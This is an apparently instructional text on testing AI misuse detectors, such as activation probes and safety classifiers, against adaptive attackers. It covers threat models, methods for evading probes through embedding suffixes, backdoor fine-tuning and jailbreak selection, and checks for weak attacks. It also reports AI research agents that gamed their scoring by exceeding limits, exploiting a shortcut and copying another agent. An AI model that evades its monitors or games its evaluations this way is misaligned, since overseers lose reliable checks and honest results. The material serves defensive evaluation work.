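Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. A gradient shows which small changes would lower the detector's score, while a score shows only whether the last change helped. Seeing whether an attempt was blocked gives only a yes or a no. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) shows that feedback can help an attacker a great deal. Blandfort and Graham asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write examples that would be missed by a probe for high-stakes conversations, in which a lot of harm or benefit is possible. In the first batch, 8.0% of the attempts succeeded. After each batch GPT-5 learned which attempts had worked and briefly why, and in the second half of the run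 63.6% succeeded.

A provider can also flag exchanges without telling the user, for instance by sending them to human reviewers, but information may still leak. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, describes attackers who need only response times. In a cascade, where a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, a pause before the answer could reveal that the first detector had reacted. A threat model that assumes the attacker gets no feedback should therefore account for delays, account warnings and bans as well as error messages.

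The last part of describing an attacker is stating which actions the attacker is permitted to take. Most users can only type words. Someone who runs the model can also change its input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, including to values that match no token. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can change its weights through further training. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so this attacker doesn't always need a copy of the model.

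Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, tested all three kinds of action, mainly on Llama 3 8B. With embeddings, they optimised a single 16-position suffix to work on many requests. The strongest attacks cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the model still gave harmful help 90% of the time. Attacks in real words were less successful. The researchers tuned these separately for each of 20 requests and found no universal version. In the fine-tuning test, they trained the model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared, while keeping its activations close to normal.

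Small details of what the attacker is allowed to do can also affect the results. In Blandfort and Graham's printed examples, GPT-5 wrote both the user's message and the assistant's reply. A real user controls only the message, so the failure rates they report may be higher than an ordinary user could achieve. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the attacker more explicitly in their tests of *BASIS*, a detector of prompt injections that reads the model's attention patterns. Their standard attacker can insert any text into the data the model processes but cannot change the developer's instructions, alter the model or see its internal states. They also test a stronger attacker who receives the probe's scores.

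### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Researchers usually shorten these lists to three labels.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | yes | sometimes | no |
| Detector weights and threshold | yes | usually not, but the attacker may train a substitute | no |
| Training data | yes | sometimes, or a similar sample | no |
| Feedback | gradients and scores | often scores | whatever the service shows its users |

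Papers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently, so two papers can report "black-box robustness" against attackers with very different advantages. Bailey and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who sees the model's output scores and the probe's score, but no gradients. Nasr and colleagues classify access to a model's output scores as black-box, with a stricter black-box setting where the attacker sees only the final output. Blandfort and Graham also call their test black-box, although GPT-5 received a description of the probe and a verdict on every attempt.

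A single label such as "white-box" also doesn't distinguish access to the model from access to the detector. Suppose a company offers an open-weight model through a website and protects it with a private probe. The attacker has white-box access to the model but only black-box access to the probe. This combination is realistic, and a test in which the attacker lacks the model's weights would understate the danger.

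### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. Only the key, a short secret, has to stay private. Users can replace a key in minutes, but replacing the whole system can take years, and too many people know how the system works for it to stay secret.

The design of an internal-state detector includes the layer it reads, the type of classifier and the training procedure. Employees know these details and may move to other companies, and Anthropic and Google have published papers about their probes. A provider that assumes attackers will never learn the design is relying on secrecy that it cannot verify or easily restore once lost.

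Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer a mathematical argument for openness. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine, and a closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one. Malicious hackers are more willing to make that effort because they usually gain more from finding a flaw. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems with no effort, and it assumes that a flaw can be fixed if a well-meaning hacker finds it first.

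The assumption that finding flaws leads to fixing them is doubtful for probes. Bailey and colleagues retrained a probe on all their earlier embedding attacks for more than 70 rounds, and each time they could still find a new attack that evaded it. If flaws are found but not fixed, publishing a detector's details may help attackers more than defenders. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies, because it is about what a defence should withstand, and a company can test its detector against fully informed attackers without publishing anything. Secrecy can be a useful addition. Vassilev and colleagues say that limiting public information and the detail of a model's outputs may make attacks harder, though this can also inconvenience legitimate users.

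### Claims that depend on a secret

A claim about a detector can reasonably depend on a secret if the claim names the secret and the provider can replace it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) makes such a claim about an image detector. The attacker knows everything except one fixed string of bits, treats that string as a random variable, and plans the attack around its likely values.

The value of a secret is easy to define. Let $S(a,k)$ be the joint success rate of attack $a$ against a detector with secret $k$, and let $\mathbb{E}_k$ be the average over the secrets the provider might have drawn. Then

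$$\mathbb{E}_k\!\left[\max_{a}\,S(a,k)\right]\;\ge\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_k\!\left[S(a,k)\right]$$

The left side is the success rate of an attacker who has learned the secret and picks the best attack for it. The right side is the success rate of an attacker who knows only how the provider draws secrets and has to choose one attack in advance. The difference is how much secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate.

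Suppose a provider picks one of two probes at random. One attack succeeds 90% of the time against probe A and 10% against probe B, and another does the reverse. An attacker who knows which probe is in use succeeds 90% of the time, and one who doesn't succeeds 50% of the time, so secrecy lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points. If a third attack succeeds 80% of the time against either probe, the uninformed attacker uses that one, and secrecy lowers the success rate by only 10 points. Feedback can shrink this difference further, because an attacker who sees a block can try another attack.

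Keeping a probe's weights secret may protect very little if most probes share the same weaknesses. Bailey and colleagues found that embedding attacks on a logistic-regression probe also evaded a more complex neural-network probe. Attacks on an anomaly detector evaded probes that read the prompt, but attacks on probes did not evade anomaly detectors. Retraining may not change the weights much either, because logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Training it again on the same data from a different random start gives almost the same probe. To get a substantially different one, a provider would have to change the data, the layer or some deliberately random component.

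To test whether keeping part of a detector secret protects it, an evaluator can give the attacker the detector's design and a sample of similar training data but withhold the secret. The attacker trains several substitute detectors, looks for attacks that evade them all, and runs the finished attacks on the real detector with whatever feedback the threat model allows. The evaluator should repeat this for several independently drawn secrets, then reveal each secret and let the attacker start again. Comparing the attacker's success rates with and without the secret gives an estimate of how much secrecy contributed.

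The fine-tuning test by Bailey and colleagues used this kind of substitute. The attacker trained detectors alongside the altered model, and the defender then trained new ones from scratch. The altered model evaded the new versions of every type of detector it had been trained against, and some other types too. This is a severe test, because the attacker controlled the model whose activations the new detectors had to read. *Revisiting JBShield* tested a text attack on JBShield, which flags a prompt only if its activations score highly for both a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" concept. The attack lowers the toxic score, and it still worked after the researchers recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt. They concluded that the weakness came from JBShield's design rather than from one particular calibration.

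A small gap between public and secret tests can be hard to interpret. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a system that detects when a provider secretly replaces one model with another. The attacker trained against 64 public checks, and the researchers kept 32 others secret. The anomaly score was 54.6 on the public checks and 57.9 on the secret ones. Both scores were at least 36 times the detection threshold, so the attack failed even on the checks it was trained against. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much secrecy helps against an attack that works. The researchers did not repeat the split for their strongest attacker, whose score was only 4.19.

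A substitute for the detector can also be a poor copy of it. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), an attacker trained a model to ignore a chosen passage while its attention to the rest of the text looked normal. The attacker matched one measurement of attention almost exactly, but the detector used the ratio between that measurement and another. The other measurement shifted, so the altered model looked more abnormal. This failure is not evidence that the detector could resist a direct attack. When the researchers targeted the ratio, they still did not obtain a working hidden behaviour. That is better evidence for the detector, though they regard the question as open.

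The claim "Our probe resists adaptive attacks" is too vague to check. A provider could instead write: "Attackers knew the probe's design and training data but not its weights. They could see whether a request was blocked but not the probe's score. They obtained harmful help on 6 of 100 requests, and on 58 when they also had the weights." Readers can then decide how much they trust the provider to keep the weights private. The provider should also explain how it would replace the weights after a leak, and should test the replacement against the old attack prompts and a new search for attacks.

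### Worst-case and realistic access

Researchers disagree about how much access a test should give the attacker. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), by researchers at the data company Scale AI, argues that tests should prioritise realistic threat models that reflect what real attackers might do. On this view, breaking a probe by manipulating input embeddings reveals little about a chatbot that accepts only text. Vassilev and colleagues agree that black-box attacks are the most practical, but explain that researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system performs against the worst-case adversary.

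A black-box test gives the attacker the same access it would have to the deployed service, but the result also depends on how good the chosen attacker is. Blandfort and Graham gave four language models the same access to the same probe. Over the whole run, 48.9% of GPT-5's attempts to evade it succeeded, compared with 3.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. An evaluator who had used only GPT-OSS-120B would have thought the probe almost impossible to evade.

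Embedding attacks avoid some of this dependence because gradients make the search much easier. They also have a simple logical relation to text attacks. Every token has an embedding, so anything an attacker can do with text is also possible with embeddings of the same length. With the same requests and the same threshold, it follows that

$$W_{\text{text}}(t)\le W_{\text{embedding}}(t)$$

This inequality applies to the true worst cases, not to measured rates, which are only lower bounds on them. It also requires the suffixes to be the same length. Bailey and colleagues fixed their embedding suffix at 16 positions but let their text suffixes grow, so the inequality does not strictly apply to their two attacks.

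A hypothetical probe, with invented results, illustrates how the conclusions differ. The probe protects a hosted chatbot and is tested on 100 harmful chemistry requests under three threat models. Its threshold is the same in all three and flags 1% of benign prompts.

| Attacker | Joint successes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Types text, sees blocks, knows nothing about the probe | 4 of 100 | Outsiders of this skill, with this much effort, rarely succeed. Better attackers may do so more often. |
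| Types text, sees blocks, knows the design and trains a substitute | 35 of 100 | Keeping the weights secret does not protect at least 35 requests once the design leaks. |
| Controls input embeddings, has all weights and gradients | 96 of 100 | The model can give harmful help while its activations look benign to the probe. Whether text can produce such activations is still unknown. |

The provider could truthfully publish the first result, but it would be wrong to call the probe robust on that basis, because the second shows that text attacks work. The third would be a good reason not to rely on the probe if attackers could ever supply embeddings directly, but it would not show that a chatbot user could succeed with 96% of the requests.

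Full access is realistic for open-weight models, but an attacker who runs the model privately can simply delete a probe instead of evading it. Davies points out more generally that people who hold the weights can remove any guardrail. An embedding attack is therefore most useful for testing whether activations reliably reveal harmful behaviour, even when real attackers are unlikely to use it.

### What official guidance asks for

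In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for developers. They state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that the safeguards work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The threat model belongs in the first step. A policy such as "users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks" should become a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so, and the institute considers it valuable to add the threat actors and any assumptions. In May 2025, the institute published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards are adequate.

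The principles leave developers free to use white-box or black-box tests. Evidence can come from red-teaming the whole system or single components, from tests on existing datasets, or from automated attacks, and developers should involve third parties in gathering or assessing it. The principles do not cover security measures against model theft, so a developer can follow the principles while assuming that its weights stay private, but it should state that assumption in the claim.

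NIST's taxonomy mainly supplies vocabulary. The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is the final version, and NIST posted a corrected copy that April. The taxonomy's guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses accessible to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck". It also notes that published results often cannot be compared because they rest on different assumptions.

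The UK principles understandably allow developers to withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved. But an outside tester who does not know which layer a probe reads is a weaker attacker than a former employee who does. A report of third-party testing should therefore list what the developer told the testers, in the same terms it uses for the attacker's knowledge.

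## Building an adaptive attack and checking that it is strong

After fixing the threat model, the evaluator has to look for the best attack it allows. If the search finds nothing, it may have been a poor search. Adaptive attacks are easiest to see with image classifiers, because an attacker with full access can follow a gradient and anyone can check the result.

### Two conditions at once

When a detector guards an image classifier, an adversarial example has to make the classifier choose a wrong class without raising an alarm. Let $f(x)$ be the class the classifier chooses for image $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that a positive value means an alarm. For a chosen wrong class $t$ and a cap $\epsilon$ on the alteration, the attacker needs an image $x'$ with

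$$f(x')=t,\qquad g(x')\le 0,\qquad d(x,x')\le\epsilon$$

The first two conditions together are the image version of joint success. The cap is easy to enforce, because the attacker can trim any pixel that has moved too far after each step. The other two conditions depend on neural networks and can't be enforced this way. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this makes detectors harder to evaluate than plain classifiers. With a plain classifier, the attacker can make the one difficult condition the quantity to minimise, but a detector adds a second difficult condition that still has to be handled.

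In their 2017 re-test of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by treating "detected" as one more class. Suppose the classifier computes a score $Z_i(x)$ for each of $N$ classes and chooses the highest, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. The combined classifier has $N+1$ classes with the scores

$$G_i(x)=Z_i(x)\ \text{ for } i\le N,\qquad G_{N+1}(x)=\bigl(1+D(x)\bigr)\max_j Z_j(x)$$

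As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class has the top score exactly when $D(x)$ is positive. For example, if the highest ordinary score is 6, the extra class scores 9 when $D(x)$ is 0.5 and 3 when $D(x)$ is −0.5. An attack that gets the combined classifier to choose class $t$ has therefore met both conditions, so the evaluator can use any attack that works on ordinary classifiers.

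The search can still get stuck. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-tested Deep Neural Rejection, a detector designed from the start as an extra class. The original attack was too short, and it sometimes entered the rejection class and stayed there. Running the attack for longer and changing its objective to keep it out of that class reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 75% to 3%.

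### Why a weighted sum can stall

A more common approach gives each condition a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to meeting the condition. The attacker then minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x')+\lambda\,g(x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evading the detector matters relative to fooling the classifier. A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the attacker controls only two numbers, $u$ and $v$, which start at 0 and must stay between −1 and 1. The losses are

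$$c=1-2u,\qquad d=4u-2v-1$$

The classifier chooses the wrong class when $c\le 0$, and the detector stays silent when $d\le 0$. At the start $c=1$ and $d=-1$, as for an ordinary image that gets the right label and no alarm. Raising $u$ fools the classifier but also alerts the detector, while raising $v$ calms the detector. Solutions exist. At $u=0.6$ and $v=1$, for instance, $c=-0.2$ and $d=-0.6$. But the weighted sum is

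$$c+\lambda d=(4\lambda-2)\,u-2\lambda\,v+(1-\lambda)$$

For any positive weight, the search lowers this sum by raising $v$ to 1. How it changes $u$ depends on the sign of $4\lambda-2$.

| Weight λ | Where the search ends | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | u = 1, v = 1 | −1 | 1 | wrong class, but an alarm |
| 0.5 | u = 0, v = 1 | 1 | −3 | no alarm, but the right class |
| 1 | u = −1, v = 1 | 3 | −7 | no alarm, but the right class |

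No weight works from this starting point. Below 0.5 the search raises $u$ too far, above 0.5 it lowers $u$, and at 0.5 it leaves $u$ unchanged. An evaluator who gave up after a dozen weights would report that the defence is robust.

Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem "perturbation waste". The attack uses up the change it is allowed to make by pushing far past a condition it has already met, while the other condition is still unmet. Losses in real networks curve, so some weight may work, but the attacker doesn't know which in advance, and the right weight may change during the search.

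Their first remedy is to work on one condition at a time. Each step lowers only the classifier's loss if the image is not yet classified as the target class, and only the detector's score if it is. In the example, suppose each step changes every relevant number by 0.1 in the direction that helps. Five steps raise $u$ to 0.5, which fools the classifier. The next step raises $v$, which helps with the detector, but it also lowers $u$, so the step after that has to restore $u$. The search keeps alternating and meets both conditions after 15 steps, at $u=0.5$ and $v=0.5$.

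The second remedy avoids the backtracking by removing from each step the part that would affect the other condition, so that the step is at right angles to the other loss's gradient. From the starting point, this means raising $v$ twice as fast as $u$, which keeps $d$ at exactly −1. Ten steps of 0.05 in $u$ and 0.1 in $v$ lead to $u=0.5$ and $v=1$, where the classifier is wrong and the detector's output has not changed.

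Bryniarski and colleagues tried the two methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The results below are for a cap of 0.01 per pixel and a false-positive rate of 5%. An attack counts as a success only if the classifier outputs the target class and the detector does not flag the input.

| What the detector examines | Designers' best attack | One condition at a time | Right-angled steps |
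|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the activations of planted decoy patterns | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hidden-layer activations, read by a trained classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Disagreement with a second, transformed network | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 99% |

With the more usual cap of 0.031, right-angled steps succeeded every time against all four detectors. The second detector is the closest to a probe, and the more sophisticated method did much worse on it at the tighter cap. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage evaluators from applying their attack blindly to new defences. Their result for the fourth detector is less direct than the others, because they rewrote its code and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. They sent their altered images for the first two detectors to the designers, who confirmed the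 results. This check guards against an attack that works only on the evaluator's own copy of a defence.

### Signs of a weak attack

Any bug in an attack makes the defence look better, so people who test their own defence have little reason to investigate when an attack does poorly. Several checks can show that an attack is weak even if no one has found a stronger one.

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to plot an attack's success rate against the size of the alteration it is allowed to make, and to confirm that the rate always rises with that size. With no cap on the alteration, the attacker could replace the image with an ordinary photograph from another class, so the success rate should be close to 100%. If it isn't, the attack's search is faulty. The original attack on Deep Neural Rejection failed this check on all ten images that Pintor and colleagues tried. They also ran two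 standard automated attacks on six other published defences. Even with no cap, each attack failed on at least two of ten images for every defence. They consider the robustness figures for these defences unreliable, but they report no stronger attack, so the defences may still be as good as their designers claim.

For prompts, which have no distance cap to lift, the evaluator can switch off the detector instead. The joint success rate should then equal the rate at which the attack jailbreaks the model without a detector. Suppose an attack gets harmful help on 8 of 100 requests with the detector off and 5 of 100 with it on. The detector stopped three attempts, so the 5% success rate is low mostly because the attack was bad at jailbreaking.

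An adaptive attack should also do at least as well as the static attacks available to the same attacker. The designers' own attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector would have failed this check. *APEX* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, guards against this failure. In one of its attacks, an AI model rewrites an instruction hidden in the material an agent reads. The original wording stays in the pool of candidates, and the evaluators use it if no rewrite does better.

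Different kinds of search can fail against different defences, so it helps to try several. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of AutoPGD, an automated attack that adjusts its own step size, changing only the loss it minimised. Against one defence, the first version left accuracy at 99% and the second cut it to zero. Against another, the first cut accuracy to 3% and the second left it at 68%. Either version alone would have made one of these defences look much stronger than it was, so evaluators should report the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves.

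Tuning can also stop too early. If an evaluator tries weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 and gets the best result with 10, the best weight may be 100 or 1,000. The evaluator should widen the range until results get worse at both ends. For settings where higher values just use more compute, such as the number of steps, the evaluator should raise the value until further increases no longer help.

Pintor and colleagues turned several such checks into six automatic indicators, each of which detects a known way that gradient-based attacks fail. The first two detect obfuscated gradients. The last column gives accuracy under attack before and after they repaired the evaluation.

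| Indicator | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Defensive distillation, 95% to 1% |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among nearly identical inputs | Random image transformations, 32% to 0% |
| Silent success | The search finds a working image but returns a later one that fails | Discontinuous activation function, 67% to 9% |
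| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Ensemble of diverse networks, 48% to 0% |
| Transfer failure | The attack beats a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Image compression, 74% to 1% or less |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no cap | Deep Neural Rejection, 75% to 3% |

Most of these evaluations triggered more than one indicator, so no single repair explains the whole fall in accuracy. Pintor and colleagues found silent success in four widely used software libraries, whose implementations of the standard attack returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had worked. It affected 23% of the images in the original test of the discontinuous activation function. The repaired attack on that defence still triggered two indicators, which suggests that the defence's accuracy could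 fall below 9%.

Three of the indicators are easy to apply to text attacks that use no gradients. The evaluator can keep the best prompt instead of the last one, check whether the search was still improving when it stopped, and check whether prompts that evade a substitute probe also evade the real one. An evaluation that triggers no indicator may still have missed a better attack. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

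### Testing the attack on a planted weakness

Another way to check an attack is to run it on a defence that is certain to be breakable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such a defence from the one under test, so that the new version keeps any features that might confuse the attack.

In the test from Zimmermann and colleagues, the evaluator makes two sets of altered copies of one ordinary image. The copies in the inner set differ only slightly from the original, and those in the outer set differ by exactly the permitted maximum. The evaluator then replaces the classifier's last layer with a new linear layer trained to tell the two sets apart, leaving the other layers unchanged. If the new layer separates the sets perfectly, every image in the outer set is a permitted alteration that changes the classifier's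 answer. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this altered classifier, starting from the ordinary image. Because solutions are known to exist, a failure means the attack is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on at least 95% of images.

The attack must also do much better than random guessing given about the same number of attempts. Otherwise the planted weakness may be so large that any attack would find it. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty, for example by adding more images to the inner set. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random guessing at that level.

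A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the outer set contains only images that the detector accepts, so the planted solutions meet both conditions. However, the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one of those. An attack that passes both versions probably takes the detector into account.

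Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, but the test also revealed weak attacks on the other two. The attack on the first found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less. The second defence was a detector that reads a network's hidden activations. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack aimed at both conditions scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

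Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but its users had set it to move the classifier away from its own answer instead of the true label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four attacks that had already broken their target defences failed the test, including the one that Bryniarski and colleagues used on the decoy-pattern detector. These errors matter less, because those defences are still broken and an even stronger attack may exist. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a trustworthy claim of robustness, but it does not prove that a defence is robust.

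Zimmermann and colleagues worked only with images, and they expect designers of unusual defences to write their own tests. Their method would suit a linear probe, which is also a simple final layer on a fixed network. An evaluator could take harmful prompts that the probe catches, add rewordings that still get harmful answers from the model, and train a copy of the probe to flag the originals but let the rewordings through. An attack that starts from the originals and can't evade this copy would be too weak to provide much evidence about the real probe. Without a distance cap, the evaluator would have to judge which rewordings are near enough for a good attack to find. Random rewording would again provide a baseline.

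### Taking the defence into account when choosing an attack

Attackers face the same conflict between two conditions in language models, where they want both a harmful answer and activations that look harmless. Bailey and colleagues found that attackers can evade activation probes and anomaly detectors. They qualify this finding in the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, where they report that some probe designs are more robust than others and that evading a detector can make the model worse at a complex task, in their case writing database code. In an earlier version, they measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1% and estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew many random resamples of the data and recomputed both the threshold and the recall for each one. Resampling the threshold matters because recall sometimes changes sharply between false-positive rates of 1%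 and 2%, and the wide error bars then show that the measured recall is uncertain.

The performance loss that Bailey and colleagues found is encouraging for defenders, since it suggests that an attacker can't always evade the detector while keeping the model fully capable. It also means that an evaluator needs to score the quality of the harmful answer.

An evaluator can adapt to a defence without inventing new attacks by choosing which existing attacks to use against it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measured how much this choice matters. They used 100 harmful requests, nine fixed jailbreak methods and three open-weight models. For each combination of request, method and model, they sampled thousands of answers that began in different ways and had another model judge whether each was harmful. This gave a risk score, roughly the probability that the model's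 answer will be harmful.

Their defence steers the model away from openings that often led to harmful answers in earlier samples. For each request, they chose the best of the nine methods in two ways. The defence-blind choice was the method with the highest risk score before they applied the defence, and the defence-aware choice was the method with the highest score after they applied it. They used separate samples to choose the method, set up the defence and measure the result, so a lucky score during selection could not inflate the measured risk. The table gives the risk that remained with the defence in place.

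| Model | Defence-blind choice | Defence-aware choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.565 | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.478 | 0.638 | 0.160 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.007 |

On Gemma 3, the defence-blind choices scored 0.971 without the defence, and the defence appears to remove over 40% of that risk. The defence-aware choices scored slightly lower without the defence, at 0.913, but lost only about 5% once it was added. Part of the gap probably comes from ties. The two rules shared no top method in only 14% of comparisons on this model, too few to account for a difference of 0.302. In many of the other comparisons, several methods must have tied for strongest without the defence, and only some of them stayed strong against it.

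The small difference on Qwen may mean that the defence is very effective on that model, or that none of the nine methods suits it, in which case choosing more carefully among them can't help. Zhou and Wang also built a new attack for Gemma 4, using the risk that remained after the defence as feedback. Before the defence, the new attack scored 0.795, compared with 0.628 for the best single fixed method. With the defence in place, the scores were almost equal, at 0.397 and 0.396. Choosing the best of the nine fixed methods separately for each request scored much higher, at 0.638, which suggests that a varied collection of attacks can be more effective than one elaborate search.

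These results do not translate directly into success rates against a probe, because the defence changes how answers begin and flags nothing. Zhou and Wang present it as a diagnostic tool that nobody should deploy. The measurements also take a lot of computation, at up to 10,000 generated answers per prompt. Still, the danger of ranking attacks on an undefended model and then testing only against the winners probably applies to detectors too.

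### AI agents as evaluators

According to Nasr and colleagues, the best way to attack most image defences was to write code by hand for each one. This takes skill and time, which may be why so many designers reused old attacks. AI agents can now do some of this work.

In 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published *AutoAdvExBench*, an early benchmark of how well agents can break published defences against adversarial images. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of those taken from real research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but 13% and 30% of the real defences. These models are now old, so the figures are less useful for estimating what current agents can do than for showing that exercises can be a poor guide to how well agents break real defences.

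*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a more open-ended job. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. It then repeatedly proposed, wrote and tested its own algorithms without human direction. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 19 of the 40 past the classifier. The agent's best algorithms from two independent runs got 30 and 32 past it.

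The agent mostly combined and retuned existing algorithms, and it did much worse in a separate test without the library. This casts doubt on earlier evaluations, because evaluators could have made the published attacks much stronger with more work. Poor tuning may partly explain why Nasr and colleagues judged gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. In a second experiment, algorithms that agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded in every test against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injections, while the best conventionally tuned algorithm succeeded in 82% of tests.

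*Claudini* provides limited evidence about internal-state detectors. Its filter reads text, and the attackers had the filter's weights and gradients. An attack succeeded if the filter classified a harmful request as safe. No second model had to answer the request, so the experiment measured only one of the two conditions. The figures of 30 and 32 are slightly optimistic because each is the best result from a run of 100 versions, all judged on the same 40 requests, though the published algorithms had a similar advantage.

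Agents can also cheat. Late in one run, after it stopped finding real improvements, the Claude agent began to exceed the permitted attack length, search for lucky random seeds and start each attempt from the previous best answer. Its score on the development task improved greatly, but its results on the held-out requests did not. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the scoring within eight attempts, and in another run it copied from a Claude agent using the same computers. The researchers excluded the shortcut from their main comparison and restarted the other run from an earlier point. Automated evaluation therefore needs held-out requests and someone who reads what the agent did, because otherwise an attack may look stronger than it is.

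*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum bar for evaluating defences. That seems reasonable when a defence fails, since others can verify the attacks the agent found. But survival shows only that one more search failed, and an agent limited to gradient-based attacks could miss a plainly worded prompt that a person would think of. Agents that converse with their target explore a different set of attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack AI agents over several rounds and adjust to their replies. Its first message alone succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a single-message test would have made every defender look almost perfect.

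Providers have started to use such systems on their own models. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's Anvil, in which Claude both searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards. Combining the two jobs lets a provider fix weaknesses quickly, but it complicates the final evaluation, because an automated attacker's failure is weak evidence of robustness if the safeguard was improved until that attacker stopped succeeding. A different attacker that uses different methods would be a better test.

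## Attacking the whole defence and counting successes

A probe is rarely a provider's only safeguard. The model itself refuses many harmful requests, a second classifier may check what the probe flags, and staff may review accounts that trigger repeated warnings. An attacker has to get past all of these and still receive useful help. Recall measures only the detector, so neither high nor low recall shows how well the whole defence works.

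### One hundred attempts in four cells

Suppose a tester makes one attempt at each of 100 harmful requests. Sixty attempts evade the detector, sixty get the model to write a harmful answer, and 25 do both. The tester could not work out the 25 from the other two totals alone.

| | Detector flags it | Detector misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| No harmful answer | 5 | 35 | 40 |
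| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The joint success rate is 25%, because only 25 of the 100 attacks both evade the detector and get a harmful answer from the model. Testing either the detector or the model alone would give a rate of 60%. The detector test would count 35 attacks that evaded detection but got no harmful answer, and the model test would count 35 harmful answers that the detector stopped.

To fill in the table, the tester has to let the model finish its answer even after the detector flags the exchange. Otherwise the tester can't distinguish the 35 harmful answers the detector blocked from the five attempts that would have failed anyway.

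If 60 of 100 attempts evade the detector and 60 produce a harmful answer, the number that do both could be anywhere from 20 to 60. The minimum is 20 because only 40 attempts failed to produce a harmful answer, so at least 20 of the 60 evasions must have produced one. Two defences with the same results for each layer could therefore differ threefold in how often they fail.

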